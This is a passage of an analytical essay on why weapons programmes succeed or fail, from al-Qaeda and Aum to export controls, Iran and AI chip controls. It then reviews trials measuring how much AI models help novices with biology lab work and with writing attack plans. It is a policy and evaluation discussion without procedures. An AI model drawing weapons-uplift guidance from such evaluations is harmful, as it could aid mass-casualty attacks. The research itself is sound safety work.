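Al-Qaeda's leaders claimed to have far more than anyone has documented. In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, Osama bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that he had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Over the following months, American forces and reporters searched the group's camps and houses in Afghanistan and found no nuclear weapon or material for one.

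There is better evidence that al-Qaeda tried to buy nuclear material. Jamal al-Fadl, a former member who had stolen money from the group before becoming an American informant, testified in New York in early 2001 that he had helped arrange a purchase of uranium in Sudan in about 1993. The asking price was $1.5 million. He said he had seen a metal cylinder, but he could not confirm that it held uranium or that the deal went through. If his account is true, al-Qaeda faced the usual risk of buying in an illegal market, and the sellers may have been swindlers.

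In August 2001 bin Laden met two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Abdul Majeed, in Afghanistan. Both later admitted under questioning that they had talked about nuclear weapons, but described the conversation as academic. Mahmood had worked on reactors and the production of nuclear material, not on bomb design. The meeting shows that al-Qaeda was interested in nuclear weapons and could reach people with relevant experience, but a few days of conversation could not have given it the material, plants or staff to build one.

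The biological project is the best documented of the three. In late 2001 a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, Alan Cullison, bought a computer in Kabul that al-Qaeda's leaders had used. In a 1999 message on it, bin Laden's deputy Ayman al-Zawahiri, a surgeon, wrote that the group had become aware of such weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Another file mentions a start-up budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Zawahiri later complained that relying on people without specialist training had wasted effort and money, and he wanted to recruit experts. Danzig would find the same weakness in Aum's project.

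Al-Qaeda recruited Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a biology degree from a university in California. The 9/11 Commission reported that he spent several months in 2001 trying to cultivate anthrax at a laboratory near Kandahar airport. The American-led invasion that autumn ended the work. In 2005 a presidential commission on intelligence concluded that al-Qaeda's biological programme had been further along than American agencies had believed before the invasion, but no public evidence shows that it had produced a usable weapon.

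### Did al-Qaeda fail at production?

Al-Qaeda's nuclear effort never reached production because the group failed to procure nuclear material, so it remains unclear whether the group could have built a weapon from stolen material.

Al-Qaeda's biological project reached a laboratory, but the work there lasted only months. Aum failed over five years and used its products in attacks, so it had many chances to find out what it could do. Al-Qaeda's project, like Libya's centrifuge plant, stopped before anyone could tell whether the staff would have mastered the work.

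Al-Qaeda may not have tried very hard either. The 9/11 Commission estimated that the 9/11 plot cost $400,000 to $500,000, about a hundred times the sum mentioned for starting the biological project. The comparison is rough, because the project probably received more money later, but it suggests that the leaders put most of their effort into methods they already understood and that worked. A terrorist group can usually choose a simpler weapon, but a state that wants a nuclear deterrent has no conventional substitute.

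### The anthrax letters and Islamic State

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from, so some doubt remains about his guilt.

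If the FBI was right, Ivins alone produced lethal anthrax, which Aum's whole biological programme had failed to do. He had decades of practice and the equipment and materials of a government laboratory, so he needed no organization of his own. The case supports Danzig's point about experience and also shows that a group's size and wealth are poor measures of the danger it poses. But the letters contained only small quantities, so they don't show that a lone scientist could have carried out an attack on the scale Asahara wanted.

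Islamic State, the jihadist group that took over large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, made the chemical weapon sulphur mustard and fired it in shells and rockets. Sulphur mustard is a blister agent first used in the First World War. Investigators from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons held the group responsible for a mustard attack on the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015. The group also used chlorine, an industrial chemical.

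Islamic State avoided several of the obstacles that Aum had faced because it held territory. It ruled Mosul, a city with a university and workshops, for three years and had no police to hide from. It could also recruit people who had worked in Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons programme. American aircraft bombed its sites and killed one of these specialists in 2015, but it could still work more openly than Aum had in Japan. Its chemical weapons were crude and killed few people compared with its guns and bombs.

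Al-Qaeda had a refuge in Afghanistan for five years, but territory alone was not enough. Afghanistan had much less industry than Mosul and no former chemical weapons programme to recruit from. The difference between al-Qaeda and the Islamic State may therefore have more to do with people and workshops than with territory.

### How little a few cases can show

Bleek counts only two non-state efforts, Aum's and the 2001 letters, that tried to make a biological weapon and spread it through the air or to use anthrax. Aum's failed, while the letters killed people. Al-Qaeda's unfinished project adds a second failure. Even if half of all serious attempts succeeded, two in a row would fail a quarter of the time, and if one in five succeeded, that would rise to 64%. The record is therefore compatible both with biological weapons being nearly impossible for such groups and with their being fairly achievable.

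The count also depends on what qualifies as a weapon. In 1984 the Rajneesh movement, a religious commune in Oregon, contaminated restaurant food with salmonella to keep voters at home during a local election. Zanders reports that 751 people became ill. He separates attacks with any harmful substance, which are old and fairly common, from attacks with agents that armies have developed for war. By his definition, the Rajneesh attack did not use a biological weapon. It was still more successful than anything Endo produced, if success means making hundreds of people sick.

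As with centrifuge programmes, short-lived failures leave few records, so the known cases probably overrepresent large, persistent or successful efforts. But police may also have stopped some promising efforts early, and governments may keep some of these cases secret.

The absence of a mass-casualty biological attack is broader evidence, because it covers every group. Leitenberg, writing in 2019, recalls that after 1995 and 2001 senior public figures predicted one within five or ten years. None had occurred by the time he wrote, and he calls several of the government exercises of the period "very highly exaggerated to hysterical". In those exercises, the attacker already had a working weapon, a stage Aum's biologists never reached. But most terrorist groups have shown little interest in these weapons, so the absence of attacks is better evidence of how rarely groups try than of how often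 a determined group would succeed.

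## Why treaties and export controls target materials and equipment

Aum Shinrikyo bought its chemicals and equipment openly because selling them was legal. Governments now try to keep weapons from such groups, and from other states, mainly by restricting these kinds of sales. That may seem odd, since Iraq and Aum had plenty of equipment and were held back at least as much by weak skills and bad management.

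Treaties and export controls target materials and equipment because officials can control these more easily than organizational know-how, even when know-how is the bottleneck. Every nuclear programme, however well run, needs fissile material, which officials can weigh, count and lock up.

### The argument of 1946

American officials worked out much of this reasoning within months of the first bombs. In January 1946 the Secretary of State set up a committee on international control under Dean Acheson, whose members included Groves, Bush and Conant. The committee asked five consultants for a plan, led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority. The others were Robert Oppenheimer and executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric.

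*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) started from the view that the American monopoly could not last. Competent scientists everywhere knew most of the basic physics, and a bomb needs much the same industry that countries build to raise their standard of living.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946 treated uranium as a promising point of control because it is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits occur only under special geological conditions. The report said control would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. It classed an activity as dangerous if it helped to obtain the raw material, turn it into fissile material or make the weapon. Its plan left most other work, such as small research reactors, in national hands.

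The consultants unanimously rejected, as the main safeguard, a system in which countries ran their own plants and inspectors checked them. Civil and military programmes share most of their steps, so an inspector would often have to judge what the operators intended. Adequate inspection of a single gaseous diffusion plant would take an estimated 300 people. They would have to understand the technology as well as the operators did, and few people that able would want a job spent looking for bad faith.

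The consultants proposed instead that an international authority should own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would then be breaking the rules, whatever their stated purpose. This is a strength of the plan, because it is much easier to find out whether a mine exists than why somebody is digging it.

They also wanted the authority to do its own research so that it would recognize new methods. They thought enrichment plants would probably always be enormous, like those at Oak Ridge, but that this was "not a law of nature". The gas centrifuge later justified their caution, since a centrifuge plant can be small enough to escape notice. This weakened the case for relying on the size of plants to detect them more than it weakened the case for controlling uranium.

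The plan failed for political reasons. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The Soviets would have had to open their territory and give up their programme, while the United States could go on making bombs until some later stage. Governments eventually adopted the arrangement the consultants had thought hopeless, in which countries run their own plants and international inspectors check them. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so the consultants were probably too pessimistic, though many countries may have had other reasons not to build a bomb.

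### Keeping the knowledge secret

Congress tried to protect the knowledge as well. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a category of "restricted data" covering all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material and using that material to generate power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission released. The maximum penalty for passing on such data with intent to injure the United States was death. Congress also banned exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until it was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. The act also controlled materials, for instance by reserving the uranium in public lands for the government.

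The secrecy didn't preserve the monopoly for long. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. Both had learned a good deal from Los Alamos before the law existed, so Congress was trying to protect knowledge that had already left the country. The consultants had not expected secrecy to achieve much. Their plan, usually known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, estimated that telling a rival the theory might save it "a year or so", or no significant time at all. Wellerstein argues in his later book on nuclear secrecy that the main Soviet difficulty was finding uranium, not discovering how the bomb worked, according to World History Encyclopedia's review, *Restricted Data*.

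The best-known attempt to enforce nuclear secrecy came in 1979, when the US government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, said he had written it using only unclassified sources. The government replied that even public facts could endanger the country once somebody had put them together.

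In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren barred *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*). He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb also requires a large, sophisticated industry and resourceful scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys". As an example, he cited a French team in the late 1930s that left an essential part of the chain reaction out of its equation, which no other physicist noticed for about a year. He gave most weight to the risk of a nuclear war, which could not be undone, whereas a wrong done to the press could be corrected later.

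The injunction lasted about six months. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources for the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then described the bomb's principles in a letter to another senator. According to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report from the time, the government dropped the case a day after a Wisconsin newspaper published Hansen's letter. Officials suspected that some of the information had come from the government's own secret court filings. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* raises the question of whether the government gave the secret away by trying to suppress it.

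No country is publicly known to have used Morland's article to build a hydrogen bomb. This fits Warren's point about industry, but it is weak evidence that the article was harmless, since few countries were trying to build one and none would have announced that the article helped.

Secrecy seems to fail soonest for general principles, which capable outsiders can work out for themselves, as the three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment did. It lasts longer for details that only a weapons laboratory can produce, such as nuclear test results. A leak is also permanent, so nobody could recall Morland's article after *The Progressive* printed it, whereas American officials could fly Libya's centrifuges out of the country.

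### Atoms for Peace

By 1953 American secrecy had failed to stop two other countries from building nuclear weapons, and it was holding back a civil nuclear industry. In December President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would share civil nuclear technology and an international agency would help keep it out of weapons. Congress rewrote the law the next year. The *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* still ban exchanges of restricted data with other countries, but now allow them under authorized agreements. The government declassified a great deal of reactor science, trained foreign scientists and exported research reactors. The IAEA opened in 1957 and developed safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections to check that nuclear material stays in civil use.

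India's first nuclear test, in 1974, exposed the weakness of the early bargain. Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it, both in return for little more than promises of peaceful use. Inspectors could have monitored the plutonium, but they could not have undone the training that American laboratories had given many Indian scientists.

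The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann has argued from the wider record that countries receiving civil nuclear help became more likely to start weapons programmes. But most recipients never built a weapon, and governments that already wanted one had an extra reason to ask for help. The offer of reactors also gave countries a reason to accept inspections, which they had not had under secrecy.

### How the rules work

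| Instrument | Began | Legally binding | International inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | Yes | Yes, by the IAEA |
| Zangger Committee | 1971 | No | No |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | No | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | Yes | No |
| Australia Group | 1985 | No | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | Yes | Yes, by the OPCW |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | 2004 | Yes | No |

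The Non-Proliferation Treaty continued the bargain of Atoms for Peace. Article IV commits its members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Article III limits this exchange by barring members from supplying a state without nuclear weapons with fissile material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing, processing or using it, unless safeguards cover the material. The clause applies to items such as a part made for a centrifuge, but not to an ordinary lathe that could make one.

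The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't list the equipment it covers, so a group of supplier governments, the Zangger Committee, drew up a "trigger list" of goods whose export triggers safeguards. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main suppliers formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, including France, which had not yet joined the treaty. Iraq showed in the 1980s how much a programme could achieve with lathes and other dual-use items, so in 1992 the group added a second list for these. It also began requiring buyers of reactors and other trigger-list goods to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

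Both groups depend on each government to issue its own licences and catch its own smugglers. Albright and Hinderstein think Khan's network adapted to this voluntary system and benefited from it, because the network found suppliers even in member countries of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Lists work less well for chemical and biological weapons, because many of the ingredients have everyday uses. Water companies use chlorine, and hospital laboratories grow dangerous bacteria to diagnose patients. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore ban weapons by purpose. Members of the first may not keep biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, and the second has a similar rule for toxic chemicals. This approach also covers substances that nobody has invented yet, but it requires judging intentions, which the consultants of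 1946 had tried hard to avoid.

The Chemical Weapons Convention relies partly on governments declaring what their industries make and letting inspectors check. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and measuring quantities would be of little use because a legal sample of a microbe can multiply. The Soviet Union joined the biological convention but still built up a secret programme that included the plant at Stepnogorsk. The Australia Group adds controls on supply. Its roughly forty member governments agree on which chemicals, microbes and equipment should need an export licence. Australia convened the group in 1985, after Iraq had attacked Iranian troops with chemical weapons made partly from Western goods.

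Khan's exposure revealed a different gap, since some of his suppliers worked in countries with hardly any relevant laws. In April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state groups, to secure related materials and to control exports, including their transport and financing. It binds even countries that never joined the suppliers' groups. A committee reviews states' progress, but the resolution sets no automatic penalty for a government that passes a law and doesn't enforce it.

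### Rules that do cover knowledge

Governments also restrict the transfer of knowledge. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers may not "in any way" assist other states to make nuclear weapons, which rules out advice as well as hardware. The suppliers' lists cover technology directly connected with the listed items, including drawings, training and consultancy, with exceptions for published information and basic research. Many export laws apply to "intangible transfers", such as an emailed design or a telephone call in which an engineer explains how to fix a machine. The United States may require a company to get a licence before showing controlled technology to a foreign employee, even inside the country.

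Governments have also tried to limit the spread of expertise. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, Europe and Japan paid former weapons scientists to do civil research, partly so that they would not sell their skills abroad. In 2006 the UN Security Council told states to prevent specialized teaching of Iranians in subjects that would help Iran's sensitive nuclear work.

Controls on sharing knowledge are much harder to enforce than controls on machines, because conversations don't pass through customs. They work best when the knowledge is tacit. A centrifuge engineer can advise only a few programmes, has to spend time with each of them and may leave a record of travel and payments. Officials therefore have a better chance of controlling help from experts than the spread of documents such as textbooks, which can reach thousands of readers.

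### What the controls achieve

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that controls can delay a programme even when goods get through. A secret programme has to buy from whoever will sell, so it ends up with materials and machines that don't suit each other or the work. Its staff then have to do extra research to make them fit, which exposes gaps in their knowledge.

Suppose a machine needs 100 different parts, and a buyer who can purchase openly has a 99% chance of getting each one in a form that fits. All 100 will fit on the first attempt about 37% of the time. If controls lower the chance for each part to 95%, all 100 will fit less than 1% of the time, and the buyer should expect about five bad parts. A good workshop may correct these in a few weeks, but a poor one may not be able to identify them. Controls of this kind therefore do the most harm to programmes that are already weak.

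She doesn't estimate how long controls have delayed any programme, and Kemp doubts that restrictions on supply are the main reason so few states have the bomb. Extra research can also help a programme, since people who have to adapt or replace foreign parts learn how the machine works.

She also wants to add on-site inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum, the prospect of a visit from inspectors or police could make a programme stop work, move equipment or destroy documents and stocks. On this view, inspections are useful even if inspectors find nothing.

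### Iran since June 2025

Iran is now a test of what happens when a country loses its plants but keeps much of its expertise. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in a war that began on 28 February 2026. The test is imperfect because Israel also killed Iranian nuclear scientists.

The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the level used in weapons, when the bombing began on 13 June 2025. In October 2025, Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, according to Castanet's *UN nuclear chief tells AP Iran isn't actively enriching uranium*.

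Before the attacks, inspectors worked in Iran almost every day. Since then, Iran has kept them out of nearly all its declared sites except the Bushehr power station. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November 2026, in which Grossi wrote that the agency could not verify where the uranium was or rule out that Iran had diverted it. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this failure of monitoring is not evidence of diversion.

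Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day but have never seen it. Vered Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear sites*, reports that its exact location is still unconfirmed. Satellite pictures show vehicles moving near tunnels in the area but not what the tunnels contain.

The bombed plants show less sign of activity. Grossi said in October 2026 that nothing indicated an attempt to repair or rebuild them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Iran has designed and run several generations of centrifuges, so lack of skill is probably not the reason. Its leaders may expect Israel or the United States to bomb a rebuilt plant, lack parts, or be building at a site nobody has found. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right until inspectors return. An Iranian deputy foreign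 minister said in November that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met.

The attacks have probably delayed any large-scale enrichment, but they also deprived other governments of their best source of information. It is much easier to bomb a plant at a known location than to destroy a few hundred kilograms of uranium that somebody may have moved, or the experience of the people who enriched it.

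### AI chips

The United States has applied similar reasoning to AI since October 2022, when it restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. Researchers publish many of their methods, but developers train the leading AI systems on many thousands of advanced chips, which very few companies can make. Chips, like uranium, are physical objects that officials can count. The rules also cover skill, since Americans need a licence to support advanced chip production in China.

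Smugglers have moved large numbers of chips despite export controls. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over the alleged diversion to China of servers from sales worth about $2.5 billion. They did not charge the company, and the allegations remain untested in court.

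Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024. The range is wide because little of this smuggling can be observed. By contrast, most known seizures of weapons-usable nuclear material since the early 1990s have involved grams, and the largest have involved a few kilograms.

The chip controls still have some effect. Smuggled chips cost more, and a buyer who collects them from several dealers may have to combine different models without the maker's support, which is the problem of ill-matched parts again. But chips are only partly comparable to fissile material. Almost all AI chips are used for civil work, and companies buy them by the million, so a large order is not a warning sign in the way an unauthorized uranium mine would be. A developer in a restricted country can also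 rent chips in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet.

Physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, but there is no fixed minimum number of chips for a capable AI system. Developers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and better methods reduce the number they need. Regulators therefore have to keep revising their limits, and Nvidia has designed chips for China that fell just below them. The US government's aims have changed too. It halted sales of one such chip in April 2025, then agreed that summer to allow them in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it agreed to sales of a more powerful chip for 25%. No treaty or international inspectorate supports the controls.

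Chip controls have one advantage over controls on highly enriched uranium. Chips go out of date within several years, so delaying a rival's purchases can keep it behind, whereas the uranium remains usable for decades. The greatest weakness of chip controls is that people can copy what the chips produce. One bomb's worth of uranium makes one bomb, but once a developer releases a trained AI model, anyone can download it and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Export controls may slow the development of the most capable systems, but they do little to stop a small group from using one that is already available.

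## What AI assistance has done for people in trials

Researchers can partly measure how much an available AI model helps a small group by giving the model to some volunteers and not to others. Such a trial can only test whether AI makes up for things the organizers don't provide. If they provide the laboratory, the materials and the goal, and each participant works alone, the trial can show whether AI makes up for missing technical knowledge or skill, but not for a missing supplier or manager. Most public trials concern biology.

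### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial in a real laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the developers' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

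The organizers gave participants goals but no procedures or training on the equipment. Participants had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI managed it (5.2%), as did five without AI (6.6%). The nonprofit that ran the trial gives the rates for each task in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

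| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The group with AI did better at four of the five tasks, but chance could explain each of these differences. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where people with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or slightly lowered the chance of success, but it probably did not triple it.

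The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit on the main measure. If AI had really raised the completion rate from about 7% to 12%, the trial would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference.

Multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks underestimates how many participants would complete them all. It predicts about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the internet group, but the actual rates were several times higher. One reason is that participants could not try to produce a virus until they had succeeded in growing cells. Another is probably that some people were good at laboratory work and did well at everything. Picking out such people is part of organizational know-how, and a group that could do it would do much better than the average suggests.

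### What forecasters expected

Most forecasters expected AI to help much more than it did. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI.

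Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, with median predicted success rates of 30% for the internet group and 40% for the AI group. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The superforecasters' medians were 8% and 16%, so they were nearly right about the internet group but expected AI to double the success rate.

Three months later, after seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters again estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change makes sense because a novice's laboratory skill is only one of many things that affect the risk.

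The median forecast for a repeat of the trial with newer models was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low if many of the 2025 failures came from mistakes that newer models no longer make.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Many participants in the trial did not have the right instructions. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Hands-on skill can only be the barrier for someone who has the right instructions, so the trial does not prove that tacit knowledge was the barrier, although some people took it as proof.

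Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against participants' conversations with the AI and their laboratory notebooks. They looked at the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right materials from a supplied set, a step that needed only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having requested the correct ones, but many had asked for several items and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used the wrong materials and another four used an unsuitable method, so only 29 could have succeeded at the practical step. Of those, 12 did.

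That is a success rate of 41%, compared with 20% for all 60 people. The higher figure may overstate how well the others would have done had they chosen correctly, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. Still, about half the group failed before their practical skill could be tested. They lacked correct explicit knowledge, even though they could ask some of the world's best AI models.

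They also did not find the mistake, despite unlimited attempts. The organizers had blocked email and messaging, so participants could not ask a colleague to check their choice. In an ordinary laboratory, a supervisor might have spotted the mistake in minutes. The trial therefore does not show how much of the trouble came from poor advice and how much from having nobody to check it.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger benefit, at least on tasks where computer work was the bottleneck. Practical skill might then become the bottleneck for more people.

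Even practical skill was less scarce than expected. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which many experts thought a novice could learn only from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Los Alamos in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five people with AI finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished.

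With so few people, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the totals don't show what novices could do alone. The observations are more useful. In early sessions, an AI model that could see and talk repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that had none. The model in the final version mostly avoided this mistake, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

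### Larger gains on paper

AI has helped people much more when the result is an answer or a plan. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, and 47 with science and programming backgrounds did longer tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe those with AI as 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but this figure is a ratio of odds. The share of correct answers was about 5% with only the internet and a little over 17% with AI, roughly three and a half times as high.

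On a test of practical problem-solving in virology, novices with AI scored 28%, novices without it scored 5%, and experts without it scored 22%. But the AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them. The novices were also overconfident. With AI, only about 45% of the answers they were completely sure of were right, and that kind of mistake can waste weeks in a laboratory.

AI made no clear difference on one long task where the organizers gave participants the key scientific paper. This suggests that much of AI's value elsewhere came from finding information. The evidence is weak, though, because the organizers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

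The early studies of written attack plans found little benefit from AI. In a red-team study RAND published in 2024, small teams played attackers and planned a biological attack with or without AI. The study found no significant difference in how workable the plans were, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The RAND study used models from summer 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's January 2024 study, with 50 biology experts and 50 students, also found no significant benefit, although the experts' accuracy improved more than the students'.

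Developers have reported larger gains from later studies in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with PhDs scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with the model as with the internet alone. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, experts averaged 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it. Even the best plans were not fully workable. These are a company's tests of its own products, and a higher score for a plan doesn't mean the expert could carry it out.

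### Why the two kinds of result differ

Zhang's and Hong's studies used several of the same models from 2025, so better models can't explain the gap between their results. A more likely reason is that someone answering a written question can hand in what the AI produces, while someone in a laboratory has to carry it out and notice what goes wrong. Hong and colleagues add that experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask.

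If this is right, people with some training should gain more from AI in practice than novices do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that basic university training in biology may be enough, because people who have it can ask better questions and judge the answers. But experts may gain less, because they already know much of what the AI could offer. Written tests with experts can't show which effect is larger in laboratory work.

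The state programmes in this history employed trained people, often in large numbers, so a trial with novices is a poor model of them. The trial is closer to the situation of Aum's biologists, though they kept trying for years and the trial lasted eight weeks.

Luca Righetti, another of the trial's authors, thinks trials may underestimate what AI can do outside them. In a post for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, he points out that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although pictures might have helped the AI work out why an experiment failed. Users improve with practice, and other companies build tools that make a model easier to use. Trials also go out of date quickly. Developers released four new leading models during this one.

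### Buying and working together

Hong and colleagues deliberately excluded buying materials and setting up a laboratory from their trial. Participants also didn't have to combine the tasks into a complete project. A participant who failed to make the DNA for a later stage could still attempt that stage with supplied material. In Libya's centrifuge programme, by contrast, a single missing component prevented the assembly of a complete machine.

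The framework that Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026 does include acquisition. Researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased AI model. Each plan had to explain how the attacker would obtain materials, equipment and people. Technical experts graded the science, and experts on terrorism, crime and security graded the practical side. To meet the study's threshold, AI had to meaningfully improve both plans written from scratch and revisions of an existing plan. It did so only for radiological attacks. After the developer added safeguards, the researchers repeated the test and the model no longer met the threshold.

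AI brought no technical improvement to the chemical plans, but it improved some practical aspects, relevant to organization and supply, when people revised plans they had already written. This suggests that AI can help with more than science, though the improvement falls short of the framework's own standard for a material benefit.

The grades are only experts' opinions of what would happen. No participant had to find a willing seller, wait for a late delivery or discover that the goods were faulty. A panel grading Libya's plans in 2002 might well have given them high marks for acquisition, since Libya had found a supplier for an entire enrichment plant. The framework hardly tests coordination, because each participant planned alone, playing a single attacker. RAND's study did use teams, but they only had to write a plan together.

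The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a more recent trial with the same limits, in which 20 novices wrote plans using either its new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. The difference in scores was not statistically significant, and one person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial can't show this because it compared the models with each other, not with the internet alone. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

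To test whether AI helps with organization, researchers would have to give teams a budget and a harmless product to build, such as a scientific instrument, and let only some of the teams use AI. The teams would have to choose suppliers, divide the work and deal with parts that don't fit. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest using incomplete or mislabelled supplies to make trials of individuals harder, and the same method could show which teams notice a bad delivery.

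Such a trial would be expensive because the organizers would have to compare whole teams. A trial with 150 teams of five would need 750 participants. Active Site's trial had 153 participants and cost $1.9 million, and four people worked on it for more than a year. Righetti expects trials with teams of experts to be even harder, since experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define.

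## Whether AI agents could supply the missing organization

Nobody has yet run a trial with whole teams, so the best evidence on AI and organization comes from agents that already run shops, check documents and write software. Groves's organization had to plan the Manhattan Project, divide the work, find and negotiate with suppliers, hire people, check quality, fit the parts together and keep it all secret. Agents have done some of these jobs in public, mostly on a small scale and with human help.

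### Finding suppliers and negotiating

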